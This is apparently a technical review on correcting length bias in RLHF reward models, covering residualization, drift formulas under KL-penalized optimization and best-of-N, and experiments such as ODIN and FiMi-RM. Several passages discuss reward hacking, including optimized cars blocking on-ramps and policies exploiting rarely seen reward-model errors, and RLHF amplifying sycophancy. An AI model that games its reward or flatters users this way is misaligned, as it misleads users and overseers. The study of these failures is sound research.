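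To test whether cleaning had uncovered real information, they shuffled each input across customers before cleaning it. The shuffled inputs gave an AUC of 0.52 without cleaning and 0.98 with it, so the information must have come from the cleaning.

Inputs with few distinct values were especially prone to leakage. A random input with full precision did not help a tree predict a random outcome, even after cleaning. When Hamdan and colleagues rounded the same input before cleaning it, the tree explained 70% of the variance in the outcome. Skewed distributions also caused leakage.

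Weaker confounders leaked less. When simulated confounders had correlations of 0.2 to 0.8 with the outcome, performance rose on five of the ten datasets. In a clinical example, a random forest used 6,016 measurements of speech from 126 people to detect attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), with an AUC of 0.71. Regressing out age, sex, education and a depression score raised the AUC to 0.86, and regressing out depression alone raised it to 0.91. After the correction for depression, shuffled inputs still gave an AUC of 0.84, so the model that seemed to detect ADHD well was probably relying largely on depression scores.

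*Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* infers the same problem from predictions of cognitive test results, which were slightly better when sex, age and education were regressed out. This is weaker evidence because the differences were small and the study did not isolate their cause the way shuffling does.

A learned reward is less vulnerable than thousands of rounded inputs because it is a single, nearly continuous number. Ratings on a short scale are more vulnerable. Suppose an AI judge rates answers from 1 to 5 in whole numbers, and the correction subtracts 0.001 points per word. A 137-word answer rated 4 then scores 3.863, and its length can be read from the decimals. Among answers with the same rating, the shortest always scores highest. GRPO would amplify this effect because it standardizes rewards within each group. If all the answers to a prompt had the same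 rating, length would supply the entire training signal.

### When the population changes

Fairness researchers have also tested whether corrections and fair models carry over to new populations. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) built prediction tasks from US census surveys, including predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000. Each task has 255 datasets, one per year from 2014 to 2018 for each of the 50 states and Puerto Rico. They compared three corrections: one changes the inputs, one constrains training, and one adjusts the finished predictions.

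The effect of each correction varied greatly by state. When a model was trained in one state and tested in another, accuracy and fairness could rise or fall unpredictably. Over time, fairness was more stable than accuracy, with or without a correction. On older census data, equalizing the rate of positive predictions between groups reduced accuracy much more when the outcome was defined by an income threshold near $25,000 than by one near $50,000. None of the three corrections is a plain regression, so these results are more relevant to the general problem of transfer than to residualization.

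Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, trained a model to identify skin conditions from photographs, using 12,024 cases from two US states, and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on the American data and 12.86 on the Colombian data. In a second application, predicting long stays in intensive care, the gap between the sexes grew from 1 to 2.7 points when the model was moved from general to cardiac units. Patients aged 45 to 64 went from a disadvantage in the general units to an advantage in the cardiac ones.

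Neither model had a fairness correction, but the study shows that a measured absence of bias can fail to transfer. A developer relies on such a measurement transferring after a correction passes its test. To find the cause, Schrouff and colleagues then reweighted the data to match on one set of variables and tested whether others still differed. For the skin model, the patients' ages, the frequency of some conditions and the images had changed.

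They also list conditions under which fairness does transfer. The gap between two groups' average predictions stays the same if the distribution of inputs within each group stays the same. Similarly, the average corrected reward at each length stays the same if the distribution of responses of that length does. If a correction has made this average equal at all lengths, it then stays equal even when the mix of lengths changes. A straight-line correction doesn't guarantee this if the average reward follows a curve as length increases.

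### Where the comparison with rewards fails

The Colombian patients differed from the American ones for reasons unrelated to the model's errors. A policy, in contrast, changes because of the reward and moves toward whatever still raises it. Optimization favors high-scoring responses at every length, so it breaks the condition for transfer even if the mix of lengths stays the same. Shifts between states made fairness better or worse unpredictably, whereas optimization tends to push a policy toward the errors that increase its reward. Ding and colleagues' finding that fairness was fairly stable over the years is therefore little reassurance about rewards.

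Other differences help the reward designer. A developer can sample responses from several policies and score them without human labels, whereas a hospital cannot produce patients from a future population. Length is also known exactly for every response, while race may be missing from the data or illegal to use.

### Checks for a corrected reward

The table shows corrected rewards for four answers at each of three lengths. In every row, the linear correlation between reward and length is zero.

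| Pattern | 100 words | 200 words | 300 words | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Average at each length |
| Uneven ranking | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, −3 | How often the longer answer wins |
| Growing spread | −1, −1, 1, 1 | −2, −2, 2, 2 | −3, −3, 3, 3 | Standard deviation at each length |

A designer should therefore compare the average, the spread and the highest scores across lengths, after subtracting each prompt's averages. The spread matters because optimization selects from the top of the distribution. In the last row, the highest-scoring answers are all 300 words long, although the average score is zero at every length.

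A nonlinear predictor, such as a random forest, can detect patterns that nobody thought to list. The designer trains it to predict length from the corrected reward and tests it on prompts left out of training. It should predict the probability of each length category, because a predictor of average length would miss the curve in the first row, where the average is 200 words whether the reward is 0 or 1. It also helps to include the type of prompt as an input and measure how much the reward improves the prediction beyond what prompt type alone provides. Otherwise, a preference for long answers on one type of prompt can cancel out a preference for short answers on another.

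Hamdan and colleagues' shuffling test also applies here. The designer shuffles the original rewards among the answers to each prompt, refits the correction and runs the predictor again. If length is still predictable, the subtraction has introduced the dependence, as it would with whole-number ratings.

These checks should then be repeated on data that was not used to fit the correction, without refitting it. Useful sets include new types of prompts, answers from other language models, short and long answers requested from the base policy, and answers selected by best-of-N with the corrected reward. The last set is the most informative because it depends on the reward being tested. The worst result matters more than the average, since a policy may move toward the kind of response that produced it. If a check fails, reweighting the new data to match the original mix of prompts and lengths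 helps locate the cause. If the difference remains after reweighting, the responses themselves have changed.

A failed check does not prove that bias remains, because longer answers may contain more facts. Comparing padded and concise versions of the same answers can distinguish length bias from the effect of additional facts.

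## Predicting what optimization does to a corrected reward

A developer can calculate much of a corrected reward's effect on response length before training a policy on it. The calculation applies to the ideal solution of the penalized objective, which reweights the base policy's responses by exp(reward/β). It shows how much protection a zero correlation between reward and length gives, and on which responses the correlation has to be zero.

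### The rate of drift

Drift is the change in a feature's average value between the base policy and the optimized policy. Optimization gets stronger as 1/β grows from zero, its value at the base policy. Suppose 1/β increases by a small amount ε. Each response's probability then changes by a factor of about 1 + ε(r − r̄), where r is the response's reward and r̄ is the current policy's average reward on that prompt. Multiplying each response's length z by its change in probability and adding up gives

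$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[z]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathbb{E}\big[z\,(r-\bar r)\big] = \mathrm{Cov}(z, r),$$

where the averages are over the current policy's responses to one prompt. So average length changes at a rate equal to its current within-prompt covariance with the reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this for any bounded feature. Their β is the inverse of the KL coefficient, so it grows with the strength of optimization.

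The form of the ideal policy was known long before language models. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, notes that physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution, and that researchers in control theory and reinforcement learning derived it before the language model literature largely rediscovered it.

The four answers about bread dough from the first section show the rate changing during optimization.

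| β | Average length (words) | Current covariance of length and reward |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 100 | 30 |
| 2 | 112 | 18 |
| 1 | 119 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 121 | 0 |

At the base policy, average length rises by 30 words per unit of 1/β. At that rate, it would have risen by 60 words at β = 0.5, but it rose by only 21, as optimization eliminated the short, incomplete answer.

### Exact formulas for the total drift

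Shapira and colleagues also give the total drift at any strength of optimization, using only the base policy's responses. With the KL coefficient β, their formula is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[z] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[z] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(z,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}.$$

The total drift therefore depends on the covariance of length with exp(r/β), not with the reward itself. When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so the two covariances differ only by a factor of about 1/β. When β is small, exp(r/β) is far larger for the highest rewards than for the rest, so a few top-scoring responses determine the drift.

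The effect of optimization on length can even reverse as β falls. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which one group of responses always scores 1, while the other usually scores 0 but occasionally scores much higher. Suppose the first group is the long answers, which make up half of the total, and that 10% of the short answers score 5. Long answers have the higher average reward, 1 compared with 0.5, so their share rises at first. But once β falls below about 3.3, the rare high-scoring short answers push the share of long answers below half, and at β = 1 it is only 15%. Subtracting 0.5 points from every long answer would remove the positive correlation between length and reward, but it would reduce that share further, to 9%.

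For a feature that a response either has or lacks, such as headings, the formula simplifies. If a share p of the base policy's answers has the feature, the share changes by

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[e^{r/\beta}]},$$

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) with and without the feature. Shapira and colleagues point out that the change is close to zero if the base policy almost always or almost never produces the feature. But this protection is limited. Suppose headings always add 2 points and nothing else affects the reward. At β = 1, their share rises from 50% to 88%, but only from 1% to 7%. At β = 0.2, even a share of 1% grows to more than 99%.

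Best-of-N has a similar formula:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}N}[z] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[z] = N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(z,\; U^{N-1}\big).$$

Best-of-N selection multiplies each response's probability by N·U^(N−1), where U is the share of the base policy's responses to the prompt that score no higher than that response. With N = 4, this weight is 4 for the best response, 0.5 for one at the median and 0.06 for one at the 25th percentile. The formula assumes that no two responses have the same score.

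### What zero correlation guarantees

Suppose a correction brings the within-prompt covariance of length and reward to zero on the base policy's own samples. The drift then starts at a rate of zero, but the rate can change as soon as the policy does. For weak optimization, the remaining drift is approximately

$$\frac{1}{2\beta^2}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(z,\,(r-\bar r)^2\big).$$

This covariance is positive when the rewards of long answers are farther from the average, in either direction, than those of short ones. Long answers are then overrepresented among the highest-reward answers, so optimization favors them even though their average reward is no higher. Zero correlation therefore removes the part of the drift proportional to 1/β but leaves the part proportional to 1/β².

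If length is independent of the reward among the base policy's responses to a prompt, optimization leaves the whole distribution of lengths unchanged, not only its average. Length is then also independent of exp(r/β), so the covariance in the exact formula is zero for every β. The same argument covers best-of-N, since U depends only on the reward.

Both results require the condition to hold within prompts. In the earlier example with a factual question and a programming task, subtracting the pooled slope brought the pooled correlation to zero. If the base policy gives the three answers to each prompt equal probability, optimizing that corrected reward at β = 1 shortens the average answer by 57 words, compared with 21 for the uncorrected reward. Prompt-centred regression on base-policy samples avoids this because it sets the average within-prompt covariance to zero, which equals the initial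 rate of drift averaged over prompts. Individual prompts can still drift in opposite directions.

All the formulas use the base policy's probabilities. Preference pairs and another model's answers are distributed differently, so zero correlation, or even independence, on such data guarantees neither result.

Lamparth and colleagues prove a stronger version of this point. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction, true reward and checking data, and change only the base policy. After optimization, the correction raises the true reward in two cases but not in the other two. Any score calculated on the checking data, even one that uses the true reward, is the same in all four cases and so cannot distinguish them.

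The data used for fitting matter as much. In their constructed reward with a squared feature, fitting on different data changed the correction from a penalty to a bonus. They calculated that, for one base policy at β = 4, the penalty would lower the average true reward by 0.10 and the bonus would raise it by 0.14. The feature had a correlation of 0.2 with true reward under that policy, so penalizing the feature also discouraged some good responses.

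### One corrected reward, three base policies

Suppose again that the raw reward is quality + 0.4 × length, with both measured in standard deviations, and that a correction fitted on data with a quality-length correlation of 0.5 has turned it into quality − 0.5 × length. Developers then use this corrected reward at β = 1 to train three base policies. Quality and length are jointly normal in each policy, with the same means and variances across all three, but the correlation between them differs.

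Lamparth and colleagues solve this kind of model. Reweighting a Gaussian by a linear reward shifts its means but leaves its variances and covariances unchanged. Each feature therefore drifts at a constant rate, and its total drift is its covariance with the corrected reward under the base policy, divided by β. For length, that covariance is the quality-length correlation minus 0.5.

| Correlation of quality and length under the base policy | Drift in length | Gain in quality |
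|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | +0.3 | 0.60 |

The correction prevents drift only for the base policy whose correlation matches the reference data. For that policy, it works at any β because Gaussian variables with zero correlation are independent. For a base policy with a correlation of 0.1, it shortens answers by 0.4 standard deviations. For one with a correlation of 0.8, answers get longer despite the penalty, because better answers are so often longer.

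#### Quality at equal distance from the base policy

Preventing drift in length does not necessarily improve quality. For the first base policy, with a correlation of 0.5, the developer could use the raw reward, remove only the true bias of 0.4, or subtract the full slope of 0.9.

| Reward | Quality gain, β = 1 | Length drift, β = 1 | KL, β = 1 | Quality gain, KL = 0.5 | Length drift, KL = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
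| Raw: quality + 0.4 × length | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| True bias removed: quality | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Full slope removed: quality − 0.5 × length | 0.75 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.87 | 0 |

The raw reward's scores are more spread out, so at β = 1 it moves the policy farther from the base policy and appears best for quality. Comparing the rewards at the same KL divergence removes this advantage. KL is a suitable measure of how far optimization has gone because it never falls as 1/β grows. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves that KL grows with 1/β at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under the current policy, divided by β.

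At a KL of 0.5, removing only the true bias gives the largest gain in quality. Dymetman shows that the reweighted policy is the closest to the base policy among all policies with the same average reward. When the reward is quality itself, the reweighted policy therefore reaches any given level of quality with the smallest possible KL, so no other reward could give a larger gain at the same KL.

Full residualization does worse than no correction in this example. It stops the drift completely, but half a standard deviation of that drift was legitimate because better answers from this policy tend to be longer. In the Gaussian model, the gain in quality at a KL of 0.5 equals the correlation between reward and quality under the base policy. That correlation is 0.96 for the raw reward and 0.87 after full residualization.

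The ranking would change if length were less correlated with quality. With a correlation of 0.1 and the slope refitted, full residualization would give a gain of 0.995, versus 0.93 for the raw reward. For a bias of 0.4, the two methods are equally good when the correlation is about 0.32. A developer who cannot separate bias from quality therefore needs at least a rough estimate of how strongly quality correlates with length under the base policy.

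### Zero correlation with strong drift

Zero correlation implies independence in the Gaussian example, but not in general. Suppose half of the base policy's answers are 100 tokens long and half are 500. The short answers always have a corrected reward of 0. The long answers score +2 or −2 equally often, perhaps because an ambitious answer either succeeds or goes badly wrong. Both groups have an average reward of 0, so reward and length are uncorrelated, and subtracting a straight line or a curve fitted to the averages would change nothing.

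At β = 1, optimization multiplies the probability of the good long answers by e² ≈ 7.39 and that of the bad ones by 0.14, before rescaling. The good ones gain far more than the bad ones lose, so the total weight of long answers rises from 0.5 to 0.25 × (7.39 + 0.14) = 1.88. Short answers keep their weight of 0.5, so the long share becomes 1.88/2.38, or 79%.

| β | Share of long answers | Average length (tokens) | Correlation of length and reward |
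|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 50% | 300 | 0 |
| 10 | 50.5% | 302 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 61% | 343 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 79% | 416 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 96% | 486 | 0.98 |

Weak optimization barely changes the average length, as first-order protection implies. At β = 10, the average has drifted by only 2 tokens, but the reward is already correlated with length again, because the bad long answers are disappearing and the remaining long ones score well. From then on, longer answers score higher on average. The correlation on the current policy's samples is therefore an earlier warning than the average length.

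Best-of-4 sampling produces a similar result. The formula with U does not apply directly because many answers have the same score, but we can count the outcomes. At least one of the four draws is a good long answer 68.4% of the time, and all four are bad long answers 0.4% of the time. In every other case, the sampling selects a short answer. It therefore selects a long answer 68.8% of the time, and the average length is 375 tokens.

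Whether this drift is undesirable depends on whether the high scores are accurate. If the +2 answers are excellent, the policy should write more of them. If the reward model is instead less accurate on long answers, optimization selects the ones it overrates, and answers get longer without getting better. The corrected reward is the same in both cases. The developer could detect the pattern by checking the spread of rewards at each length, but would need ratings of the top-scoring long answers to determine which explanation is right.

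### Estimating the drift before training

A developer can estimate the drift without training anything, because the exact formula uses only the base policy's responses. They draw many responses to each prompt, score them with the corrected reward, weight each one by exp(reward/β) and compare the weighted average length with the unweighted average. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses this kind of reweighting, with 8,192 responses per prompt, to approximate the ideal policy and calculate its KL divergence and its reward under a separate "gold" scoring model.

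The estimate becomes unreliable when a few responses carry most of the weight. In the Gaussian example, 8,192 weighted responses are about as informative as 3,000 ordinary ones at a KL of 0.5 and as 150 at a KL of 2. At a KL of 5, they are less informative than one. Reweighting can therefore predict the effects of mild optimization well, but it cannot represent a policy that mostly produces responses missing from the sample.

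Shapira and colleagues tested the simpler prediction that the sign of the average reward gap gives the direction of drift. They studied sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's false belief. For each prompt, they used system instructions to obtain 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

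They then drew new responses from a different language model and selected among them by best-of-N. As N grew, the selected responses became more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic on the others. The direction of the bias thus carried over from one model's responses to another's, which is encouraging for developers who must measure a bias before they have the final policy. A publicly released PPO-trained version of the second model was also more sycophantic than the model it started from.

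This is evidence only about the direction of drift. The experiment used uncorrected rewards and did not compare the predicted and observed amounts of drift. After a correction has brought the average gap close to zero, the gap's sign is not very informative, and the upper end of the distribution matters more. Shapira and colleagues also caution that the two system instructions may have produced differences in style, so part of the gap may reflect a preference for an encouraging tone.

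### What real training adds

The ideal solution sets the probability of each response to each prompt separately. A real policy is a neural network that uses the same weights for all prompts, so a habit it learns on one kind of prompt can spread to others. Training also stops after a limited number of steps, and Shapira and colleagues note that PPO approximates the ideal solution only near convergence and with a sufficiently flexible model. A real policy's answers may therefore still change in length even when the reward is independent of length.

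The algorithm can also change the effective strength of optimization. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group, so the initial rate of drift depends roughly on the correlation between length and reward instead of their covariance.

Responses that the base policy almost never produces are a larger problem. Suppose that every response should score 0, but the reward model gives 20 to one bad response with a probability of one in a million. The reward model's average error under the base policy is only 0.00002 points, and a sample of 8,192 responses would contain the bad one less than 1% of the time. But at β = 1, the optimal policy produces it 99.8% of the time, because making it nearly certain adds 20 points of reward and only about 14 points of KL penalty. Best-of-64 would almost never select this response because the 64 samples would rarely include it. Success under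 best-of-N is therefore limited evidence of success under reinforcement learning.

Lamparth and colleagues cite a result by Fluri and colleagues that a small expected error in the reward model does not, in general, ensure low regret. Regret is the gap in true reward between the policy that training produces and the best possible policy. The expected error weights each mistake by how often it appears in the training data, but optimization can make a rare mistake common. A correction for length has the same weakness, because a regression gives almost no weight to a kind of response that almost never occurs.

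#### When correlation with quality breaks down

The same formula applies to quality, since quality is also a property of a response. Average quality rises as long as its within-prompt covariance with the reward is positive, and falls when the covariance turns negative. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on such a breakdown in correlation. It calls a reward a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy.

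One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help regulate the flow. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when everyone drives normally. But the optimized cars block the on-ramps, which lets highway traffic move freely and leaves other drivers waiting indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation measured on human driving doesn't reflect this behavior.

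Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much the true reward changes. For single responses to prompts, it is

$$\frac{\text{gain in quality}}{\sigma_{\text{quality}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\text{gain in reward}}{\sigma_{\text{reward}}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Here ρ is the correlation between reward and quality under the base policy, and each σ is a standard deviation under the same policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average ratio of a response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the base policy, taken over the new policy's responses, minus one. The bound requires that the new policy never produces a response that has zero probability under the base policy.

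In the Gaussian example at a KL of 0.5, the bound guarantees that optimizing the raw reward improves quality by at least 0.66 standard deviations, and the actual gain is 0.96. For the fully residualized reward, the guaranteed gain is 0.40 and the actual gain is 0.87. Over-adjustment weakens the guarantee because it lowers the reward's correlation with quality. At a KL of 2, the bound is negative for both rewards, so even a correlation of 0.96 no longer rules out a loss of quality. The Gaussian policies are still improving at that KL, but other policies with the same correlation might not be.

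The bound suggests penalizing χ² instead of KL. KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so making a response a million times more likely adds only about 14 to its term, whereas the same change adds a million under χ², which averages the ratio itself. In the example with the overrated response, a χ² penalty with a similar coefficient would have kept that response rare.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the KL and χ² penalties on a language model, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one standing in for true reward. The base policy had a true reward of 16.37, and optimization without a penalty lowered it to 9.16. With the best coefficient for each penalty, the median true reward over five training runs was 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for χ². Either penalty prevented the drop, and the difference between them was smaller than the variation among the KL runs. The researchers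 chose the coefficients using the true reward, which a developer usually cannot measure during training. Unpenalized optimization also did far worse than the base policy at shortening commutes and at regulating glucose in simulated patients, although the proxy had been positively correlated with the true reward at the start.

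## What policies trained on corrected rewards did

According to the formulas in the previous section, a corrected reward limits drift in length at first but may stop doing so as the policy changes. Testing this requires comparing the length of a trained policy's answers with the base policy's, and checking whether the reward correlates with length on the trained policy's answers. Many experiments report the length comparison, but few include the second check, because researchers usually measure the correlation only once, on preference data or on answers sampled before training.

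### Length-balanced data

One way to correct a reward model is to change its training data. Singhal and colleagues dropped comparisons until, for each difference in length, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. They also tried a change that does not target length, which was to add pairs where a rejected answer to the right prompt is preferred to a good answer to a different prompt. They then trained 7-billion-parameter Llama policies with PPO, and a panel of language models judged the results.

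| Task | Reward model | Within-prompt correlation | Tokens before PPO | Tokens after PPO | Preferred to standard PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Standard | 0.72 | 100 | 230 | |
| WebGPT | Augmented | 0.35 | 100 | 139 | 49% |
| Stack | Standard | 0.55 | 203 | 257 | |
| Stack | Balanced | −0.09 | 203 | 148 | 57% |
| Stack | Augmented | 0.37 | 203 | 256 | 58% |
| RLCD | Standard | 0.67 | 59 | 94 | |
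| RLCD | Balanced | 0.62 | 59 | 82 | 44% |
| RLCD | Augmented | 0.43 | 59 | 112 | 44% |

On Stack, balancing pushed the correlation slightly below zero, and PPO made answers 27% shorter than before training. On RLCD, balancing barely changed the correlation. The table has no balanced policy for WebGPT, where the balanced reward model agreed with human labels 52.6% of the time, little better than chance.

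The correlation between reward and length predicted final length poorly. On RLCD, augmentation lowered it from 0.67 to 0.43, but the answers were longer than with the standard reward model, possibly because drift also depends on the scale of the rewards, which differs between reward models. Singhal and colleagues measured these correlations when they evaluated the reward models, not on the trained policies' outputs.

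They also tried subtracting a penalty proportional to length during PPO. On RLCD, this kept answers to 72 tokens, but the judges preferred them to the standard policy's answers only 44% of the time. On the other two tasks, the reward did not rise during training.

Bu and colleagues repeated the balancing experiment on WebGPT with Vicuna, another 7-billion-parameter model. They also trained policies on ODIN and on their own reward model, in which the weight given to length depends on the prompt. GPT-4o compared each policy's answers with those of the policy trained on a standard reward model.

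| Reward model | Correlation on test comparisons | Tokens after PPO | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | | 198 | 16% | 34% | 50% |
| Standard | 0.51 | 261 | | | |
| Length-balanced | −0.11 | 125 | 25% | 30% | 45% |
| ODIN | −0.07 | 206 | 28% | 41% | 31% |
| Prompt-dependent | −0.02 | 228 | 37% | 35% | 28% |

Balanced data again made answers shorter than before training, this time by 37%. In both experiments, a correlation of only about −0.1 came before a large drop in length. Singhal and colleagues' panel liked the shorter Stack answers, while GPT-4o mostly preferred the longer WebGPT ones. The judges may have differed because short answers suit technical questions better than open-ended ones, or because GPT-4o favors length.

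The prompt-dependent reward model produced the best policy in this comparison. That policy won more often than it lost both on questions where human raters had chosen the longer answer (40% to 30%) and on those where they had chosen the shorter one (34% to 26%). ODIN's policy lost more often than it won on the first group (26% to 40%) but won more often than it lost on the second (30% to 22%). This fits the claim that the prompt-dependent method keeps length where a prompt needs it. But Bu and colleagues report only one average length per policy, so it is unclear whether the method produced longer answers on those prompts.

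They did not measure the correlation on the policies' own answers either. Their closest test was to score comparisons from other sources with the reward models they had trained on WebGPT. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the pooled rank correlation with length was 0.66 for the standard model and between 0.23 and 0.32 for the three corrected ones. The corrections therefore removed only half to two thirds of the correlation, whereas on WebGPT they had brought it close to zero. Such data are an easier test than a trained policy's answers, because they have not been optimized against the reward model. Even on outside data, a correction can raise the pooled correlation, as Fein and colleagues' length probe did for one reward model.

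### ODIN and its re-tests

*ODIN*'s original experiments started from the same Vicuna model but used comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written and rated by volunteers. The researchers trained many policies with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler algorithm that replaces the value model with the reward of the policy's most likely answer. They varied the KL coefficient, the learning rate and other settings, and had GPT-4 compare the trained policies with the base policy on 300 open-ended prompts. They looked at the best score any run reached at each average response length.

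The base policy's answers averaged 220 tokens. At average lengths of 210 tokens or more, the best ODIN policies scored higher than the best policies trained on a standard reward model, even though some of the standard runs added a length penalty or capped the reward. Eight college students compared selected policies at three matched lengths between about 220 and 265 tokens. They preferred ODIN's answers at all three lengths, by a wider margin when the answers were longer. On four standard benchmarks, policies with equally long answers differed by less than one percentage point.

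This is good evidence that ODIN improves quality at a given length. It is weaker evidence about drift, because the study compares policies matched by length. Some of the selected ODIN policies averaged 260 tokens, so a reward with almost no correlation with length on test comparisons did not always keep answers at their original length. The researchers did not report the correlation on the policies' answers, although they note that the covariance between reward and length can keep shifting during reinforcement learning. For that reason, they tuned the size of their length penalty by hand instead of calculating it from the data. The same shift could affect ODIN, since its reward model stays fixed while the policy trains.

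Two other groups re-tested ODIN, with conflicting results. In Bu and colleagues' PPO experiment, ODIN kept answers close to their original length (206 tokens, up from 198), but its policy lost to the standard one slightly more often than it won. Zhao and colleagues compared ODIN with FiMi-RM, their own method of penalizing a fitted curve, on two larger models. GPT-4 judged the answers against the starting model's, and the win rates below are adjusted for length.

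| Optimization | Model | Characters: standard | ODIN | FiMi-RM | Win rate: standard | ODIN | FiMi-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | Qwen2.5-7B | 638 | 512 | 543 | 68.3% | 71.4% | 72.6% |
| Best-of-8 | Gemma2-9B | 756 | 684 | 534 | 62.9% | 63.5% | 66.7% |
| DPO | Qwen2.5-7B | 1,089 | 1,044 | 757 | 58.6% | 58.9% | 62.2% |
| DPO | Gemma2-9B | 1,135 | 905 | 773 | 57.4% | 58.0% | 59.5% |
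| SimPO | Qwen2.5-7B | 711 | | 549 | 53.7% | | 55.0% |
| GRPO | Qwen2.5-7B | 1,285 | | 999 | 58.8% | | 67.4% |

ODIN shortened answers by 20% in two of its four tests, by 10% in another and by 4% in the last. Neither the model nor the optimization method alone explains the pattern. ODIN did well on Qwen with best-of-8 and on Gemma with DPO, but poorly on Qwen with DPO and on Gemma with best-of-8. Each setting was run only once, so some of this variation may be chance. Differences in how well ODIN's training worked may also matter. When Bu and colleagues trained it on a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model, the reward's correlation with length fell only from 0.27 to 0.23.

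### FiMi-RM under several optimizers

In every row of the table, FiMi-RM shortened answers by 15% to 32% and had the highest length-adjusted win rate. No other correction discussed here has been as consistent across optimizers.

Most of these tests were undemanding, however, because the reward model never scored answers from the policy being trained. For DPO, it only relabeled 8,000 existing pairs of answers. SimPO, a variant of DPO that averages log-probabilities over the tokens of an answer and does not use the base policy as a reference, also learns from a fixed set of pairs. Huang and colleagues' DPO experiments with calibrated rewards had the same limitation.

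GRPO is the harder test because it keeps generating and scoring new answers. Under GRPO, the policy trained with FiMi-RM wrote answers 22% shorter than the policy trained with the standard reward model, but probably much longer than the starting model's. Zhao and colleagues don't give the starting model's average length, but best-of-8 selection with the standard reward model, which favors long answers, produced an average of 638 characters, so the starting average was probably no higher. If so, answers grew by at least 57% under GRPO with FiMi-RM, and the correction prevented less than half of the growth seen without it. Some of the remaining growth may have been worthwhile, since the adjusted win rate was also far higher than with the standard reward.

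The training data and the form of the curve also mattered. When Zhao and colleagues trained the reward models on a mixture of eight preference datasets, FiMi-RM raised the best-of-8 win rate from 62.0% to 66.6% but shortened answers by only 2%. In another best-of-8 test with Qwen, they replaced the small network that fits the curve with a straight line or a polynomial. The straight line worked almost as well as the network, with a win rate of 71.7% and an average of 501 characters. The polynomial, though more flexible than the line, did worse than no correction on both measures, with a win rate of 67.1% and an average of 722 characters.

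Li and colleagues report better performance on a range of benchmarks after reinforcement learning with DIR, which penalizes information about relative length in the reward model's internal states. These results are evidence about the quality of responses, but they don't show whether response length drifted.

### The implicit reward in DPO

Park and colleagues, who added a length penalty to DPO, checked the implicit reward on the trained policy's own answers. Its correlation with length was substantial there, although it was weak on preference data.

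Part of the difference may come from how the implicit reward is calculated. It depends on the logarithm of a probability ratio, which is a sum with one term per token. When the trained policy writes the answer, each term is positive on average, because the policy tends to pick tokens whose probability has risen. Longer answers have more of these terms, so they tend to have higher implicit rewards even if training never favored length itself. On preference data, which other models or people wrote, the terms can be positive or negative, and longer answers need not have higher implicit rewards. A correlation between length and reward on the policy's own samples is therefore harder to interpret for DPO than for a separate reward model, whose score is not a sum over tokens.

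### Judges, repeats and scale

Language models made most of the quality judgments in all the experiments so far, and these judges have length biases. Such a bias can understate or overstate a policy's quality, depending on the comparison. If GPT-4o favors long answers, Bu and colleagues' prompt-dependent policy did better than its win rate suggests, because it beat a policy that wrote more. But the same bias could explain part of its lead over ODIN, whose answers were shorter, and part of the poor result for balanced data. Zhao and colleagues reduce this problem by adjusting for length. The human comparison in *ODIN* avoids it by matching lengths, but it used only eight raters.

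The experiments are also small, with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that mostly write answers of fewer than 300 tokens. Apart from the many runs in *ODIN*, the results generally come from one policy per setting, so a difference of a few percentage points or a few dozen tokens could be noise. Bu and colleagues also selected the datasets on which they evaluated their method. They found in preliminary tests that not every combination of model and dataset produces ever longer answers, and they used datasets where this does happen.

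### Changing the strength of the correction

A more recent experiment avoids language-model judges by using mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026, not the group behind DIR) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with PPO. They first let PPO's value model learn to predict whether an answer would be correct. Then they froze it and used its final prediction as the reward, without checking any more answers.

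This score was biased toward short answers. Long answers were more often wrong, so the score should have fallen with length, but it fell more than the errors justified. Within groups of answers to the same problem that were all correct or all wrong, score and length had a correlation of −0.43.

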